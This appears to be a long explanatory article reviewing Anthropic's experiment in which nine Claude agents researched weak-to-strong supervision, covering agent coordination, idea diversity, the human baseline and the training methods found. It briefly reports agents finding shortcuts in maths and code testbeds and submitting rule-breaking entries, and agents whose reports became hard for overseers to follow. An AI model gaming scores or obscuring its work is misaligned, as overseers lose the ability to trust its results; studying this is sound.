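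If the student usually prefers whichever reply comes first, its answers mostly reflect position, and weights based on them would be useless. The agent can rewrite the question and repeat the test, or abandon the idea before spending any time on training. If the student prefers the same replies when the order is switched, the agent writes the weighting code and starts a full training run.

The agent then has the trained student judge the test questions and submits the answers. The server returns a PGR of 0.35. The agent can't tell from this score whether the weights were responsible, because it also changed the wording of the question. It therefore runs an *ablation*, removing one part of the method and measuring the effect. If the PGR is 0.34 without the weights, the weights contributed little or nothing, and the new wording probably explains the improvement. Wen and colleagues found that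 their agents usually ran many ablations and removed most of the ineffective parts of their methods.

Finally, the agent describes the result on the forum, uploads its code and decides what to try next. It could also work in a different order, for example by studying the data for hours before forming any hypothesis.

### What connected the nine agents

Agents can read in a forum post what another agent tried and how well it worked, so they can learn from a failure without repeating it. The stored code contains every detail of the method, including any the post leaves out. Other agents can rerun it, change one part or combine it with their own work.

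Wen and colleagues kept these records outside the sandboxes so that an agent could not accidentally delete them. Researchers usually publish only what worked, but the agents' logs include failed ideas and poor settings. Wen and colleagues suggest using such logs to train future agents and letting other researchers search them to avoid repeating failures.

Some later evidence suggests that the forum improves results. Chen and colleagues had teams of five agents look for ways to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They scored each method by the percentage of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. The score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the agents could not read one another's findings. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once and call the result suggestive.

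The human operators could follow the scores on their dashboard, but it can be much harder to tell what the agents are doing. The AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact describes this problem in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Its teams of four to six Claude agents also shared findings, and their results appeared on a leaderboard. A run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

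In one of these runs, the human researcher at first thought that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The team then branched off copies of the agents' conversations at various points and asked what each agent was trying to do. From these interviews, the team learned that one agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. The agents' descriptions of their work also became harder to understand as a run went on. For example, one submission's title included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

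Wen and colleagues at Anthropic had less trouble with this because they could still understand the methods their agents proposed. But understanding a finished method is easier than following how nine agents arrived at it over several days.

### What "autonomous" means here

Wen and colleagues call their agents autonomous. The agents ran the research by themselves, but within a framework that people had built.

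| People decided | Agents decided |
|---|---|
| Which problem to study | Which specific ideas to try |
| Which models and data to use | How to test an idea, and in what order |
| How to calculate the score | What code to write and which training settings to use |
| Which methods were legitimate | When to submit predictions |
| Which tools and baseline code to provide | What to share, and whose findings to build on |
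| Where each agent should start | When to abandon an idea |

About two months after the experiment, the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company, described the division of labour differently in *When AI builds itself*: "Direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played." That sentence repeats a phrase from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), though it could pass for a neutral summary. Within a week of the original announcement, Clark wrote in *Import AI 454* that agents able to propose their own research directions would remove "the only meaningful role a human played in this research".

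The claim's accuracy depends on what counts as direction-setting. The Institute acknowledges in the same paragraph that people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric. If those decisions count, the claim is right that the agents designed all the experiments, but direction-setting then includes much of the intellectual work, such as finding a problem that a computer could score. If direction-setting means only the short suggestions the agents received at the start, the claim is wrong.

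It leaves out supervision on either reading. People moved the hill-climbing to the chat testbed after agents found shortcuts in maths and code. They also patched the environment and disqualified entries that broke the rules. Anthropic gave this work more weight in its original announcement, concluding that "human oversight remains essential".

### Teams with and without starting directions

Wen and colleagues measured how much the starting suggestions helped by comparing two teams of nine agents. In the *directed* setting, each agent received a different research direction, short and deliberately vague. Anthropic's two examples are using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and reweighting the data. Clark quotes a third, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". Unsupervised elicitation covers methods that ignore the teacher, such as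 Internal Coherence Maximization. In the *undirected* setting, all nine agents received the same prompt with no direction, according to PaperAgent's *How 9 Parallel Claude Agents Surpassed Human Researchers in Weak‑to‑Strong Supervision*.

The researchers plotted each team's best PGR so far, which can never fall, against the total hours its agents had worked. The directed team's curve rose much faster and ended higher, at 0.97. Anthropic describes the undirected team's final score as "almost triple the human baseline", which means a little under 0.69.

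The undirected team therefore improved on the human score by roughly 60% as much as the directed team did. The agents could make considerable progress without human suggestions, at least once people had defined the problem and how to score it.

The difference between 0.69 and 0.97 is too large for ordinary noise in the test to explain. But only one team ran in each setting, so the comparison doesn't show how much two undirected teams would have differed. The nine agents in a team shared findings, so one lucky discovery could have helped all of them, and they aren't nine independent trials. Arcadia Impact found that repeated runs of its own experiments went much the same way, which is mildly reassuring, but its tasks were different.

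It is also unclear why the directions helped. They may have just led the agents to try different approaches, or some may have contained a valuable hint. Human judgement about which directions were promising was probably not the main reason, because Wen and colleagues report that agents succeeded in many directions where the researchers had expected them to fail. If the variety of approaches is what matters, a list of directions written by Claude might work just as well. Comparing the researchers' directions with such a list would test Clark's claim more directly than comparing them with no directions.

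### Measuring the diversity of ideas

Wen and colleagues attribute the undirected team's slower progress to *entropy collapse*, in which parallel agents converge on a few approaches and leave the rest unexplored. To measure this, they had Claude assign every idea to one of eleven families:

- self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers
- ensembles, which combine several models
- distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs
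- data filtering
- confidence weighting
- changes to the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce
- unsupervised elicitation
- curricula, which control the order of the training examples
- methods that use the model's internal activations
- evolutionary methods
- other

At each step, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the ideas that the active agents were pursuing. If *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working in family *i*, the entropy in bits is

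H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Suppose six of the nine agents work on self-training and the other three each work in a different family. The self-training group contributes (6/9) × log₂(9/6), or 0.39 bits. Each of the other agents contributes (1/9) × log₂ 9, or 0.35 bits, so the total is 1.45 bits.

Entropy (H) is easier to interpret when converted to an effective number of families, 2^H. This is the number of equally popular families that would have the same entropy.

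| Where the agents are working | Entropy | Effective number of families |
|---|---|---|
| Nine agents in nine families | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| Six agents in one family, three in others | 1.45 bits | 2.7 |
| Nine agents in one family | 0 bits | 1 |
| Five remaining agents in five families | 2.32 bits | 5 |

The undirected team quickly concentrated on a few families of approaches, especially self-training, while the directed team remained spread out. Some of that difference was built in, since the directed agents were given different directions at the start. It is more informative that they did not all switch to the same approach later, even though they could read about one another's successes.

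As the last row of the table shows, the highest possible entropy falls as agents finish, even if the remaining agents are all doing different things. Wen and colleagues therefore left out the late part of each run, when fewer than five agents were active, and marked the number of families and agents along the curves. The families are also broad, so two agents testing very different forms of self-training would count as doing the same thing.

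### Why identical agents converge

Nine copies of one model given the same prompt will tend to find the same ideas promising. Their answers vary because language models choose words partly at random, but this randomness does not give them different backgrounds or interests. Sharing results may strengthen the tendency, because an agent that reads about a successful method has good reason to try a variation of it.

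Other experiments have found the same lack of variety. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents worked in parallel on a model-training task. The researchers grouped the proposals by similarity of wording and calculated an effective number of groups from the entropy. They concluded that running agents in parallel did not ensure diversity, because identical prompts led to similar proposals. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a study called "Artificial Hivemind", which found that ideas from language models cluster in narrow regions. The survey suggests that this may be a structural property of current models, in which case adding more agents would not solve it.

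Using several different models may not help much either. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measures how much ideas differ from one another, both among AI-generated ideas and among human papers in the same research areas. The human papers scored 0.599 and the AI-generated ideas 0.554, which is 7.5% lower. Ideas from different language models scored 0.570 when compared with each other, still closer to 0.554 than to the human score.

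More diversity does not necessarily produce better results. In their August experiments, Chen and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. The diversity of the agents' ideas stayed roughly level or declined slightly while their scores kept improving. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on comparisons between better and worse responses.

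Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a research idea from an experienced human researcher and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving each of five agents in a team a different human idea did not improve their results either.

This weakens the case for assigning directions, but the two studies are not directly comparable. The August agents had to implement specific human proposals before moving on to something else, whereas the April directions were vague. The August agents also had a more structured scaffold, including a survey of earlier research that could point them to good methods. Convergence probably does less harm when agents converge on an effective approach from the literature. In weak-to-strong supervision, the undirected agents' preferred approach left about a third of the gap unrecovered.

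### How much structure helps

Before the main experiment, Wen and colleagues tried several ways of organising the agents. They summarise the lesson as "less imposed structure leads to better performance". They saw consistent patterns across many development runs but did not validate them at full scale or report scores, so the findings are best treated as practical advice from people who built such a system.

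One early scaffold made the agents follow a fixed workflow: propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, check briefly that it ran, carry out the full training, analyse the results, and start again. The agents did worse with this workflow than with none. The agent in the invented example could test in minutes whether the student had stable opinions. A fixed workflow would have made it go straight from the plan to a complete implementation, even though the idea might have rested on a false premise. With more freedom, the agents often first ran tests that needed little compute and started compute-heavy training only if the results were encouraging.

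The researchers also tried having Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas in advance. This worked much worse than letting agents develop their own ideas from a vague direction. The pool contained too many ideas of the same kind, especially self-training. Generating more ideas, checking them and having models debate them reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. Many ideas that sounded well founded also failed in practice, and agents committed to them kept using computing time after poor early results.

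Vague directions avoid both problems because they give the agents different starting points but let each one change its plans as results come in. The freedom to change plans may also explain why the specific human ideas did no apparent harm in the August study, where the agents could abandon an idea after giving it a fair try.

#### Sharing what the agents learned

Wen and colleagues compared three ways of giving agents access to one another's findings. In one version, agents searched a central database by keyword. In another, they used a more flexible tool that could search the database in several steps. In the version that worked best, the system copied all the findings into every agent's sandbox, where the agent could browse them as ordinary files.

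Keyword search works only when an agent already knows what to look for. The more flexible tool should have solved this, but the agents mostly sent it short, keyword-like queries. With local copies, they came across relevant results they would not have thought to search for. Wen and colleagues compare this to how researchers who read widely find connections that a targeted search would miss.

Agents that can easily see everyone's findings might also copy the current leader, so different starting directions may matter more when agents share information freely.

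#### Choosing the next experiment

Wen and colleagues preferred to let the agents decide what to try next rather than use *evolutionary search*, a more formal way to organise research. In evolutionary search, the system keeps a collection of ideas, selects some by score and creates variations of them. It can preserve diversity by giving more attempts to neglected approaches, even when their scores are low. The researchers preferred to leave the choice to the agents because a score does not show why an experiment failed.

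For example, a method may score below zero because its *gradients*, which determine how training changes the model's parameters, have grown so large that training breaks down. An evolutionary search that uses only the score might discard the whole approach. An agent can read the training log, recognise the problem, choose smaller training steps and run the experiment again. Wen and colleagues expect this judgement to improve as language models improve, while a fixed search rule will not.

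Evolutionary search can still be effective. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes ideas and a separate program has them coded and tested. In the first round, the model proposes 50 or 80 ideas, depending on the task. In later rounds, it creates some ideas by combining earlier ones that beat the starting method, and others by looking at a sample of earlier ideas and proposing something different. The share created by combining grows over time.

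On one task, the system looked for better ways to train a small model to solve maths problems. Within ten rounds, it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student achieved in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On another task, it cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with 2.1 minutes for the best human solution.

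Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas in later rounds, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet produced the best maths result two rounds after the first, when it found a simpler training formula and carefully adjusted its settings. It then kept returning to that formula.

Si and colleagues saw a greater loss of diversity when they used reinforcement learning instead of evolutionary search. They trained the model Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas by rewarding each idea according to its experimental result. The average result improved, but the best result did not. On the language-model task, the number of ideas that were versions of two simple changes rose from 51 of 128 in the first batch to 119 of 128 by the end. The two changes were replacing one standard component with another and averaging copies of the model saved at different points in training.

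An idea earned nothing if its code failed to run, and ideas the model had thought about longer failed more often, so the model could raise its average reward by thinking less and repeating simple ideas that reliably worked. In research, however, one excellent idea is usually more valuable than a hundred modest ones.

Anthropic's agents converged for a different reason than the model in Si and colleagues' experiment, where the training itself rewarded repetition. Claude's parameters did not change during Anthropic's experiment, so the undirected team's preference for self-training came from the model's existing tendencies and from what the agents read during the run. Different prompts could counteract that with almost no extra effort. Si and colleagues briefly tried penalising similar ideas, rewarding length and showing the model its earlier attempts, but saw no clear improvement and stopped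 those runs early.

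## The comparison with the human researchers

Before the agents started, two of the five authors spent seven days on the chat testbed tuning four methods from earlier papers. Tuning a method means trying different settings, such as the size of each training step or the number of passes through the data, and keeping those that work best. Their highest PGR was 0.23.

Wen and colleagues do not say which two authors did this work, but at least three of the five had already published on closely related methods.

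### Four methods and a prompt

The simplest of the four methods trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and when training stops matters. When Burns and colleagues trained large students on ChatGPT comparisons, the students' accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because they were starting to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05. Burns and colleagues did not count this as a valid method, since finding that moment requires the correct answers.

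A variation uses only the labels the teacher is confident about. For example, it might keep a comparison the teacher labels 0.95 and drop one labeled 0.55. If the teacher's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, the remaining labels contain fewer mistakes. But the student has fewer examples to learn from, and most of them are easy. The method also keeps any mistakes the teacher makes confidently.

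The third method, unsupervised elicitation, starts from the student's own judgements. Anthropic's version is *zero-shot*, meaning the student judges each pair without first seeing any solved examples. Wen and colleagues give no further details, but Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues describe a method of this kind in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They show the model each pair twice, once with the claim that reply A is better and once with the claim that reply B is better. An untrained model may accept both claims, so the researchers label the one it finds more credible as true and the other as false, then fine-tune the model on these labels.

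Internal Coherence Maximization is a more elaborate way to do the same thing, but Shrivastava and colleagues found it slow and hard to reproduce. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors. On one set of chat comparisons, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. These problems would be good reasons to choose a simpler version as a baseline.

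In the fourth method, critic training, the student reads the two replies and writes a critique, which the teacher can use when choosing a label. Reinforcement learning then makes helpful critiques more likely. Without correct answers, it is hard to tell which critiques helped, because one that corrects the teacher can look the same as one that misleads it. The small size of the models may also have limited this method. Wen and colleagues report that approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed at this scale and might work on more capable models.

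Wen and colleagues describe four tuned methods, and their graph includes a fifth method, zero-shot prompting, in which the researchers ask the untrained student which reply is better. They used a highly optimised prompt that Anthropic had developed for its own base models. According to Wen, Ankner and colleagues, it makes a base model behave like a general assistant. This baseline involves no teacher or fine-tuning, so it shows how much the student can do before any method has improved it.

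Two of the graphs mark the human score with a grey square. The square is the strongest human baseline according to one caption, and an implementation of the 2023 method from Burns and colleagues according to the other. If both captions are right, the oldest of the five methods scored highest after a week of tuning.

### The agents' result and its cost

The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Anthropic calls these five "further" days because the agents continued from where the two researchers had stopped. The nine agents worked a combined 800 hours.

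Nine agents working around the clock for five full days would log 1,080 hours. The actual total was 800 hours, or about 3.7 days per agent. Some agents probably stopped early, since Wen and colleagues mention a late stage in which fewer than five were still active. If all nine had worked for three days and about three had continued for the other two, the total would be about 800 hours. "Within five days" may also mean less than five full days. Wen and colleagues do not give each agent's starting and stopping times, so it is unclear how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

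The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, for the use of Claude and the computing power to train models. This excludes the salaries of the people who built the testbeds and the scaffold, and probably also the many earlier development runs. In their August study, Chen and colleagues put the cost at $4 per agent-hour, but they counted only the use of Claude.

### What the comparison holds equal

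The two researchers and the agents worked with the same teacher, student and chat data, and the same test determined their scores. The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 therefore reflects a real difference between their final methods, but the conditions under which they developed those methods were much less equal.

| | Human researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 9 |
| Time | 7 days | Within 5 further days |
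| Working hours | Not stated | 800 |
| Starting point | Four methods from earlier papers | Working code for those methods |
| Task | Tune the four methods | Find any legitimate method |
| Number of experiments | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cost | Not stated | About $18,000 |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The most important difference is that the two researchers were finding out how well four existing methods could work, while the agents could combine those methods, replace them or invent new ones. Even perfect tuning could not have raised the researchers' scores above what the four methods allowed. To compare research ability, Anthropic would have had to ask the researchers for the highest score they could reach by any legitimate means.

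The agents also had a head start because they began with code for the four methods, but this probably explains little of their lead. The methods were already public, and a capable coding agent could have rebuilt most of them fairly quickly. The code saved the agents some time and gave them an example of an approach that scored about 0.2, but it did not show them how to reach 0.97.

Wen and colleagues also do not say whether the two researchers behind the human baseline used AI coding tools, which Anthropic's alignment teams valued highly by late 2025. If the researchers did, the experiment compared people assisted by AI with AI agents working mostly by themselves.

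The researchers who set the human score belonged to the team that built the test and wanted to know whether agents could do this kind of research. They had no incentive to make the baseline as strong as possible, since another week of work on it would only have made their main result less striking. This weakness is common in machine learning papers and does not imply bad faith. The team also deliberately made the testbeds challenging for a good reason: a problem that existing methods had nearly solved would have left the agents little to find. But that choice of problem partly explains the low human score.

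Some of the differences favoured the human researchers, who knew how their colleagues had built the testbeds and had years of experience with weak-to-strong methods. Anthropic has released the data and the baseline code, so anyone who thinks the human score is too low can try to raise it.

### Whether 0.23 was a low score to beat

A score of 0.23 is respectable by the standards of earlier work. The student models that Burns and colleagues trained on ChatGPT comparisons almost never recovered more than 20% of the gap. Their models and data were different, but the similar results suggest that Anthropic's researchers did not apply the standard method unusually badly.

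Other methods designed by people have done much better on a similar task. In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues tested simple label-free techniques on Alpaca, another collection of chat comparisons. Fine-tuning a model on its own zero-shot judgements, after removing contradictory ones, almost matched fine-tuning on the correct labels. Across their main datasets, which also covered school maths and truthfulness, their best simple method recovered 91–99% of the gap.

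These percentages are not directly comparable with PGR. Shrivastava and colleagues measured the gap from the untrained model, whereas PGR measures it from the weak teacher. For Alpaca they used a model with 70 billion parameters, more than 17 times as many as Anthropic's student, and a larger model has more knowledge to bring out. They also used only about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, training on the correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points, while the label-free methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to near-chance accuracy.

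The result shows that 0.23 is not a general limit on what people can achieve without reliable labels. Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that closing most of the gap on datasets like Alpaca was "not a very high bar". But the result does not show that a person could easily have reached 0.97 with Anthropic's two small models, because Anthropic's researchers tuned a method of the same general kind and got no higher than 0.23.

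They also found that a small error in a prompt can weaken a baseline. The prompts in the released code for Internal Coherence Maximization ended with an unnecessary space. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so a separate space tends to come before a number. When the researchers added a space after "The capital of France is", the model continued with "1300KM from Spain" instead of "Paris". Removing the space from the task prompts slightly improved zero-shot accuracy, and it helped more when the prompt included a few examples with random labels. The April baselines may not have had this flaw, but a mistake like this is hard to notice when nobody is trying to get the best result from the baseline.

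### Could people have done as well with as many experiments?

The agents may have won only because they tried more things. Each training run took less than two hours, so 800 hours was enough for at least 400 runs, even if each agent trained only one model at a time. Two people with one processor each, training day and night for a week, could have done about 170. Both figures are rough because either side could have trained several models at once, and the agents spent part of their time on analysis and small tests. But the agents almost certainly explored far more ideas than two people who were tuning four methods. People who ran as many experiments with the same freedom might have found methods as good or better.

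Anthropic answers that the agents' advantage is being able to run many experiments cheaply. The company suggests that agents may be able to "brute force" their way to findings that would otherwise require a researcher with excellent taste. On this view, limiting the agents to as many experiments as two people can manage would remove what makes them useful.

Although the objection is valid as a point about research ability, Anthropic is right about the agents' practical value. A company deciding how to spend its research budget has little reason to care whether an agent's average idea is as good as a person's, as long as spending the money on agents produces better results.

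By a rough estimate, the agents and the human researchers cost about the same. Anthropic does not state the researchers' hours or pay, but at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, plus computing power. The agents cost $18,000, including computing power. The human cost could easily be half or double this estimate, but the agents do not seem to have won by spending vastly more money.

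Giving the human researchers equal working time would be far more expensive. Two people would need ten 40-hour weeks to work 800 hours, which would cost $120,000 at $150 an hour. Two experts with ten weeks and complete freedom would probably score well above 0.23, but it is much less certain that they would reach 0.97. People with a limited number of experiments might also have skipped the unpromising-looking directions in which the agents succeeded, which suggests that running many experiments did make up for weaker judgement to some extent.

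The starting directions that people gave the agents don't explain the lead over the baseline either, because the team that got no directions still reached almost three times the human score.

A more informative experiment would give human researchers the agents' starting code, access to the scoring server, the same computing power and permission to try any legitimate method. It would also need several human teams, because it is hard to tell from one pair of researchers how much results vary between pairs. Wen and colleagues did not run such an experiment. Chen and colleagues later recruited 28 experienced researchers for a larger comparison, but those researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

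### What a fourfold score means

*Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) describes Claude as having "roughly four times the effectiveness of human researchers". The figure comes from dividing Claude's PGR of 0.97 by the human researchers' 0.23, which gives 4.2. PGR measures how well a trained student performs, so the ratio does not measure the ability of whoever designed the training.

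The ratio also depends heavily on the choice of scale. PGR starts at the teacher's accuracy, so even a student with a score near 0 may answer most questions correctly. In the invented example used earlier to explain PGR, scores of 0.23 and 0.97 correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%. The same two results can support very different headlines:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| PGR | The agents' score is 4.2 times as high |
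| Accuracy (invented figures) | The agents' student is 1.2 times as accurate |
| Share of the gap still open | The people left 26 times as much |
| PGR gained per working hour, assuming eight-hour days for the people | The people gained 2.2 times as much |

The last comparison is unfair to the agents because existing methods closed the first part of the gap, which is easier to close than the rest. However, it is no more arbitrary than dividing one PGR by the other, and it makes the human researchers look better than the agents.

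Results on other tasks also count against a general fourfold advantage. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested how much four AI agents could improve on strong published methods across 20 scientific machine-learning benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in Anthropic's experiment, had the highest average improvement, 10.4%. Most of that came from three benchmarks, with gains of 64.4%, 46.4% and 14.7%, and the average on the other 17 was only about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged slightly less, 9.6%, but was the best agent on nine benchmarks, compared with six for Opus.

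A percentage improvement on a scientific benchmark isn't the same as an increase in PGR, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 4.2. They do show that one model's lead over human work varies enormously with the problem and the strength of the existing solution. Weak-to-strong supervision left a great deal of room above the baseline. When there is less room, or the human competition is stronger, the result can be quite different. In the Stanford experiment on training a small language model faster, for example, the best human solution remained far ahead of what the automated search found.

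The evidence supports the narrower claims. Nine Claude agents, given tools and starting directions by people, found a much better method for this test than two experts found by tuning four earlier methods. The agents also took less calendar time, probably at a similar cost. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* is accurate if "human researchers" means those two people. The article overstates the study's rigor by calling it "a controlled experiment", because the two sides differed in their task, their hours and probably the number of experiments they ran. Wen and colleagues' own summary, "These agents outperform human researchers", is also too general. Clark warns that many caveats apply, but he discusses only the starting directions and the method's failure to transfer to a larger model, not the human baseline.

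Wen and colleagues also conclude that automating research on problems with a clear score is "already practical". This claim depends much less on the human baseline. A method that recovers nearly all of the gap for $18,000 could be worth having even if a better human team could have matched it, provided the method is sound and works on data the agents didn't use to develop it.

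## The training methods the agents found

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods and give a PGR and pseudocode for each. All five have to deal with unmarked errors in the teacher's labels. Four use the student's knowledge to find the doubtful labels, and the fifth relies on the teacher's confidence.

| Method | PGR | What decides how far to trust a label | What happens to a doubtful label |
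|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search with an evolution strategy | 0.93 | Agreement with the student's internal states | It rarely appears in the training data |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | The student's answers to several prompts | A corrected probability replaces it |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | The labels of examples that the student represents similarly | The student never trains on it |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | The teacher's confidence | The student trains on it later, in smaller steps |
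| Epiplexity | 0.62 | How much the student improves on the example during training | It moves towards 0.5 |

Comparing the teacher's labels with the untrained student's own judgments helps if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the teacher judges 65% of pairs correctly, the student judges 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 56% of the pairs, and 81% of those shared answers will be correct, compared with 65% of the teacher's answers overall. If both models have the same bias, such as a preference for long replies, their agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

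### Rewarding consistent answers

The method that scored 0.93 begins with *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS. The paper's first author, Collin Burns, later led the OpenAI study of weak-to-strong generalisation.

As a model processes a text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. CCS looks for a direction in the space of hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so it doesn't need to be given correct answers.

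The agent applied this idea to the order of the replies. It showed the student every pair twice, once in the original order and once with the replies swapped. A *probe*, a simple formula that gives each number in the hidden state a weight, then turned each hidden state into a probability that the first reply is better. If *p* is the probability for the original order and *p*′ the probability for the swapped order, the two should add up to 1. CCS chooses the probe's weights to minimise

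[*p* − (1 − *p*′)]² + min(*p*, *p*′)².

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises indecision. Without the second term, a probe that always gave 0.5 would have zero loss. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, and two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. A probe that favours whichever reply comes first might give 0.9 and 0.8, for a loss of 1.13.

The agent trained one probe for each layer of the student and kept the one with the lowest loss. The probe sorts the replies into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is better. In their tests, Burns, Ye and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. The agent instead chose the interpretation that matched the teacher's labels on most of the pairs. This works even with a poor teacher, as long as its labels are right more often than wrong.

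Next, the agent gave each pair a weight. When the probe and the teacher agreed, the weight was the higher of their two confidences. When they disagreed, it was the lower of the two, multiplied by a small number ε. Suppose ε is 0.1, the probe's confidence is 0.9 and the teacher's is 0.7. The pair has a weight of 0.9 if they agree and 0.07 if they disagree, so agreement makes it about 13 times as likely to enter the training data. The agent drew a new training set according to these weights, included both orders of every pair, and fine-tuned the student once on this set with the teacher's labels.

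#### Refining the student by trial and error

After this warm-up, the agent switched to an *evolution strategy*, which improves a model by testing random changes instead of calculating gradients. It made a small random change to part of the student's LoRA parameters, the additional numbers that fine-tuning adjusts. It tested the student with that change and with the opposite change, then moved the parameters towards the better version. The larger the difference in performance, the further it moved them.

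Each test used 200 random training pairs and no labels. The score for a pair was

(1 − |*p* − (1 − *p*′)|) × |2*p* − 1|,

where *p* and *p*′ are now the student's own probabilities. The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence.

| Student's behaviour | *p* | *p*′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the same reply in both orders | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Prefers whichever reply comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
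| Cannot decide | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent repeated the whole procedure with 16 random seeds. For each test question, every student judged both orders, and the agent averaged *p* and 1 − *p*′. It then discarded the highest 15% and lowest 15% of the students' answers and averaged the rest.

Wen and colleagues do not say how much each stage contributed to the score, or how much came simply from averaging 16 students.

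#### What the probe might be detecting

The direction the probe finds is more safely called "truth-like" than a "truth direction", the term Wen and colleagues use. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, some probe tracks it and achieves the lowest possible CCS loss, so the loss cannot distinguish knowledge from other features.

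They also showed that this happens in practice. They took prompts asking whether a film review was positive and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, they added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the hidden states.

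The evolution strategy has the same weakness. A student that always chose the longer reply with complete confidence would earn a perfect score of 1. Length is a realistic concern. Canavan and colleagues tested whether CCS and similar methods could tell safe computer commands from malicious ones, and the methods did poorly, partly because they picked up features such as answer length.

The teacher's labels provide some protection against a probe that tracks something irrelevant, because it would agree with the teacher on only about half the pairs and the weights would be close to random. The danger is that the probe tracks a feature the teacher also favours, in which case the weights would strengthen the shared bias. The test included RM-Bench, where style and substance can favour different answers, so a student that relied mainly on length or polish would have been unlikely to reach 0.93.

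Using an evolution strategy may also have helped. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that evolution strategies exploited flaws in a reward less than reinforcement learning did. They attribute this to the way an evolution strategy improves a whole neighbourhood of similar models, which makes it harder to settle on one narrow way of exploiting the reward. Wen and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary training on the same consistency score, so it is unclear whether this mattered here.

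### Correcting the labels with Bayes' rule

The second method, EM posterior, scored 0.78. It treats the teacher as a *noisy channel*, an engineering term for a line that sometimes garbles the messages it carries. The correct answer is the message sent, and the teacher's label is the message received. By estimating how often the teacher mislabels each kind of answer, the agent can work out which answer is probably correct.

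It first needs a *prior*, the probability that reply A is better before anyone looks at the teacher's label. The agent gets this from the untrained student by asking it about each pair in several wordings and in both orders. Three wordings and two orders, for example, give six answers. For each answer, the agent records the margin, which is the log-probability of A minus that of B. A margin of 0 means the student gives A and B equal probability, and a margin of 1.39 means it gives A a probability of 0.8.

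Suppose the prior for A is 0.8 but the teacher says B. On pairs like this one, the teacher says A 60% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. It therefore says B 40% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probability that A is better once the teacher's label is known:

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73.

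The teacher's disagreement lowers the probability only slightly, because this teacher is not much better than a coin toss. A more reliable teacher would have reversed the label:

| Teacher says A when A is better | Teacher says A when B is better | Probability of A after the teacher says B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.31 |

The method estimates a separate pair of error rates for each example from four features:

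- the teacher's confidence
- the student's average margin
- how much the margin varies between wordings and orders
- whether the teacher and student agree

The agent has no correct answers to check these rates against, so it chooses the formula for the error rates that makes the teacher's actual labels most probable, given what it knows about each example. The student's opinions in effect stand in for the missing answers, so if the student is consistently wrong about some kind of reply, the method can mistake the teacher's correct labels for errors.

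The pseudocode also departs from a textbook noisy channel. The direction of the student's margin and whether the teacher agrees with it together determine the teacher's label, which the channel is supposed to predict, so the method uses some of its evidence twice. Its posteriors may still be good training labels, but they are not exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give.

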